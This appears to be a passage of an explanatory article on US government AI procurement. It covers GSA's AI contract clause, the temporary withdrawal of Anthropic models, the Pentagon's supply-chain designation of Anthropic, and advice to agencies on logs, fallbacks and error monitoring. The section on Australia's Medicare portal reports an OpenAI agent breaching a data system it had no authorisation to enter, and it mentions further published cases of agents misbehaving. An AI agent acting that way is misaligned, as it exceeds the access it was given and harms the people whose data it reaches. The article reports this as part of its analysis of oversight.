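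The sharpest disagreement was over politics, and the final text has not resolved it. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language from the final text, and Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who had warned about the $1 deals, responded with "Hallelujah". But vendors must still provide documentation on the principles when asked, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase with no agreed meaning.

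In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that testing for bias was hard to criticise, but that officials could use the phrase to exclude a vendor whose answers they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for this than earlier ones. That view would be more convincing if the government could suspend a model only for a stated reason. As it is, an official could run an undefined test, dislike the result and stop using the model the same day.

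The treatment of models that anyone can download is also unsettled. The publisher of a fully open model releases its code, training data and weights (the numbers the model learned in training), while the publisher of an open-weight model releases only the weights. Contractors must pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to suppliers of open-weight models, but not to suppliers of fully open ones. GSA has good reason to be wary of a foreign model whose training outsiders cannot inspect. However, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft, had argued in a July letter that open-weight models protect customers from dependence on one provider. An agency that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the publisher does later.

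GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, so the clause could change again. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but thought parts of the clause could still deter technology companies from selling to the government.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

No vendor can guarantee continuous supply if a government can order it to stop. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the withdrawal alongside an executive order from the same month, which asked companies to give the government early access to their top models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but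 the article concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for buyers to plan for another withdrawal.

GSA's clause would have been little help, because a vendor under an immediate order cannot offer 30 days of side-by-side testing, and "reasonable efforts" would not require it to break the law. Customers could presumably switch to Anthropic's older models, but only if someone had checked that these did the work well enough.

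A short interruption can cause a long delay. Suppose the pensions office answers all 3,000 of its daily letters with the tool but only 2,000 without it. An interruption of 13 working days, the length of the withdrawal, would leave a backlog of 13,000 letters. If overtime then allowed the office to answer 3,300 a day, it would need about 43 working days to catch up. If a second tool let the office answer 2,800 letters a day during the interruption, the backlog would be only 2,600, and the same overtime would clear it in nine days.

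### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances from the Defense Department that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and demanded a right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* treats this dispute as the background to GSA's first public draft of the clause. The government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

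The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier able to influence its model could interfere with an operation it disapproved of. Anthropic argues that a company may set limits on what it sells and defend them publicly, and that the government punished it for doing so.

The courts have split, though both rulings could survive because they concern different laws. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear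 its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The security argument applies to any vendor that hosts its own model, even one that has never objected to a customer's plans, because the vendor can change how the model behaves. GSA evidently shares part of this worry, since at a public session in July it asked about covert changes to a model that affect its output. If the ability to alter a model is the risk, testing the model regularly or running a copy that the vendor can't reach addresses it more directly than excluding a vendor that stated its limits openly. Testing is a weaker answer for a military operation, though, because a refusal could come when nobody has time to switch.

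GSA's March draft would have added a similar demand to civilian contracts through a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped this in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A vendor's use restrictions that don't conflict with the clause may therefore still apply to civilian agencies.

An ordinary office can lose a tool because of a dispute it has no part in. The Food and Drug Administration's move off Claude, for example, had nothing to do with how well its chatbot worked.

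### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

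The government had not bought the agent, so no contract term could have prevented the delay. GSA's clause requires vendors to report a material violation within 72 hours, but it binds only companies whose contracts it covers. Only a law could require an AI company to notify an organisation that is not its customer.

The case also shows why it matters when a deadline starts. If a company's agent breaks into a system in June and the company doesn't discover this until the end of August, it could comply fully with a rule that allows seven days from discovery, and the victim would still hear nearly three months late. A duty to report promptly therefore does little unless companies must also look for such incidents. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. That suggests the company was investigating and disclosing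 cases, but on its own timetable.

### Logs, a fallback, an owner and people who can read results

An agency that uses a model for important work needs its own record of what the model did. For the pensions office, that means keeping each letter, the tool's draft, the clerk's changes, the date and the model version. If the vendor reports that an update on 3 March made the model less accurate, the office can find every reply drafted since and recheck the ones that matter most. Without the record, it would have to recheck every reply or risk leaving errors uncorrected.

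GSA's clause requires vendors to provide a summary of an AI agent's recorded steps, the sources it retrieved and which human reviewers had access, through an interface that the agency's software can read. The summary has to cover only what the system records, and the clause describes it as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Zava suggests pulling one summary during the pilot to see what is missing. The office should then copy the logs to its own storage, because logs that only the vendor holds can be lost if the vendor leaves. The copies will contain pensioners' personal details, so the office also needs to limit who can open them and decide when to delete them.

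The fallback should not fail for the same reason as the main tool. An older model from the same vendor helps if the vendor retires the new one, but not if the government bans the vendor. Two assistants from different companies may both run on the same underlying model, so the office has to ask which model each one uses. A model on the agency's own computers is the hardest to withdraw, but the agency needs equipment and engineers to run it. For many offices the realistic fallback is clerks with templates, which works only while enough clerks remember how to write letters without the tool.

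Whichever fallback it chooses, the office should rehearse using it. Two branches could run on the fallback for a day every three months and count how many letters they answer. A second tool that passed its test a year ago may have changed since, and a rehearsal would let the office find out before an emergency.

Under GSA's clause, a vendor reports violations to the contracting officer, who may manage dozens of contracts and not know which branches use the tool. The pensions office should also name one person who receives every notice, keeps a list of the models in use and their retirement dates, and can suspend the tool without calling a meeting. A deputy should do this when that person is away.

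Finally, the office needs staff who can tell a real decline from a bad week. Suppose they mark 100 randomly chosen replies each week and investigate if four or more contain a serious mistake. If the true rate of serious mistakes is still 1%, this rule will raise a false alarm about once a year. If the rate has risen to 4%, they have a 57% chance of catching it in the first week and an 82% chance within two weeks, well before the vendor's notice in the earlier example. A rise to only 2% would take about seven weeks on average to trigger an alarm. The marking takes one caseworker about 17 hours a week, which is little work spread across forty branches.

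Checking the model's answers would be expensive for a town council with one chatbot. A small body could check fewer answers and accept that it would notice problems later, or share the work with others that use the same product. It could also avoid using the model for decisions that are hard to reverse.
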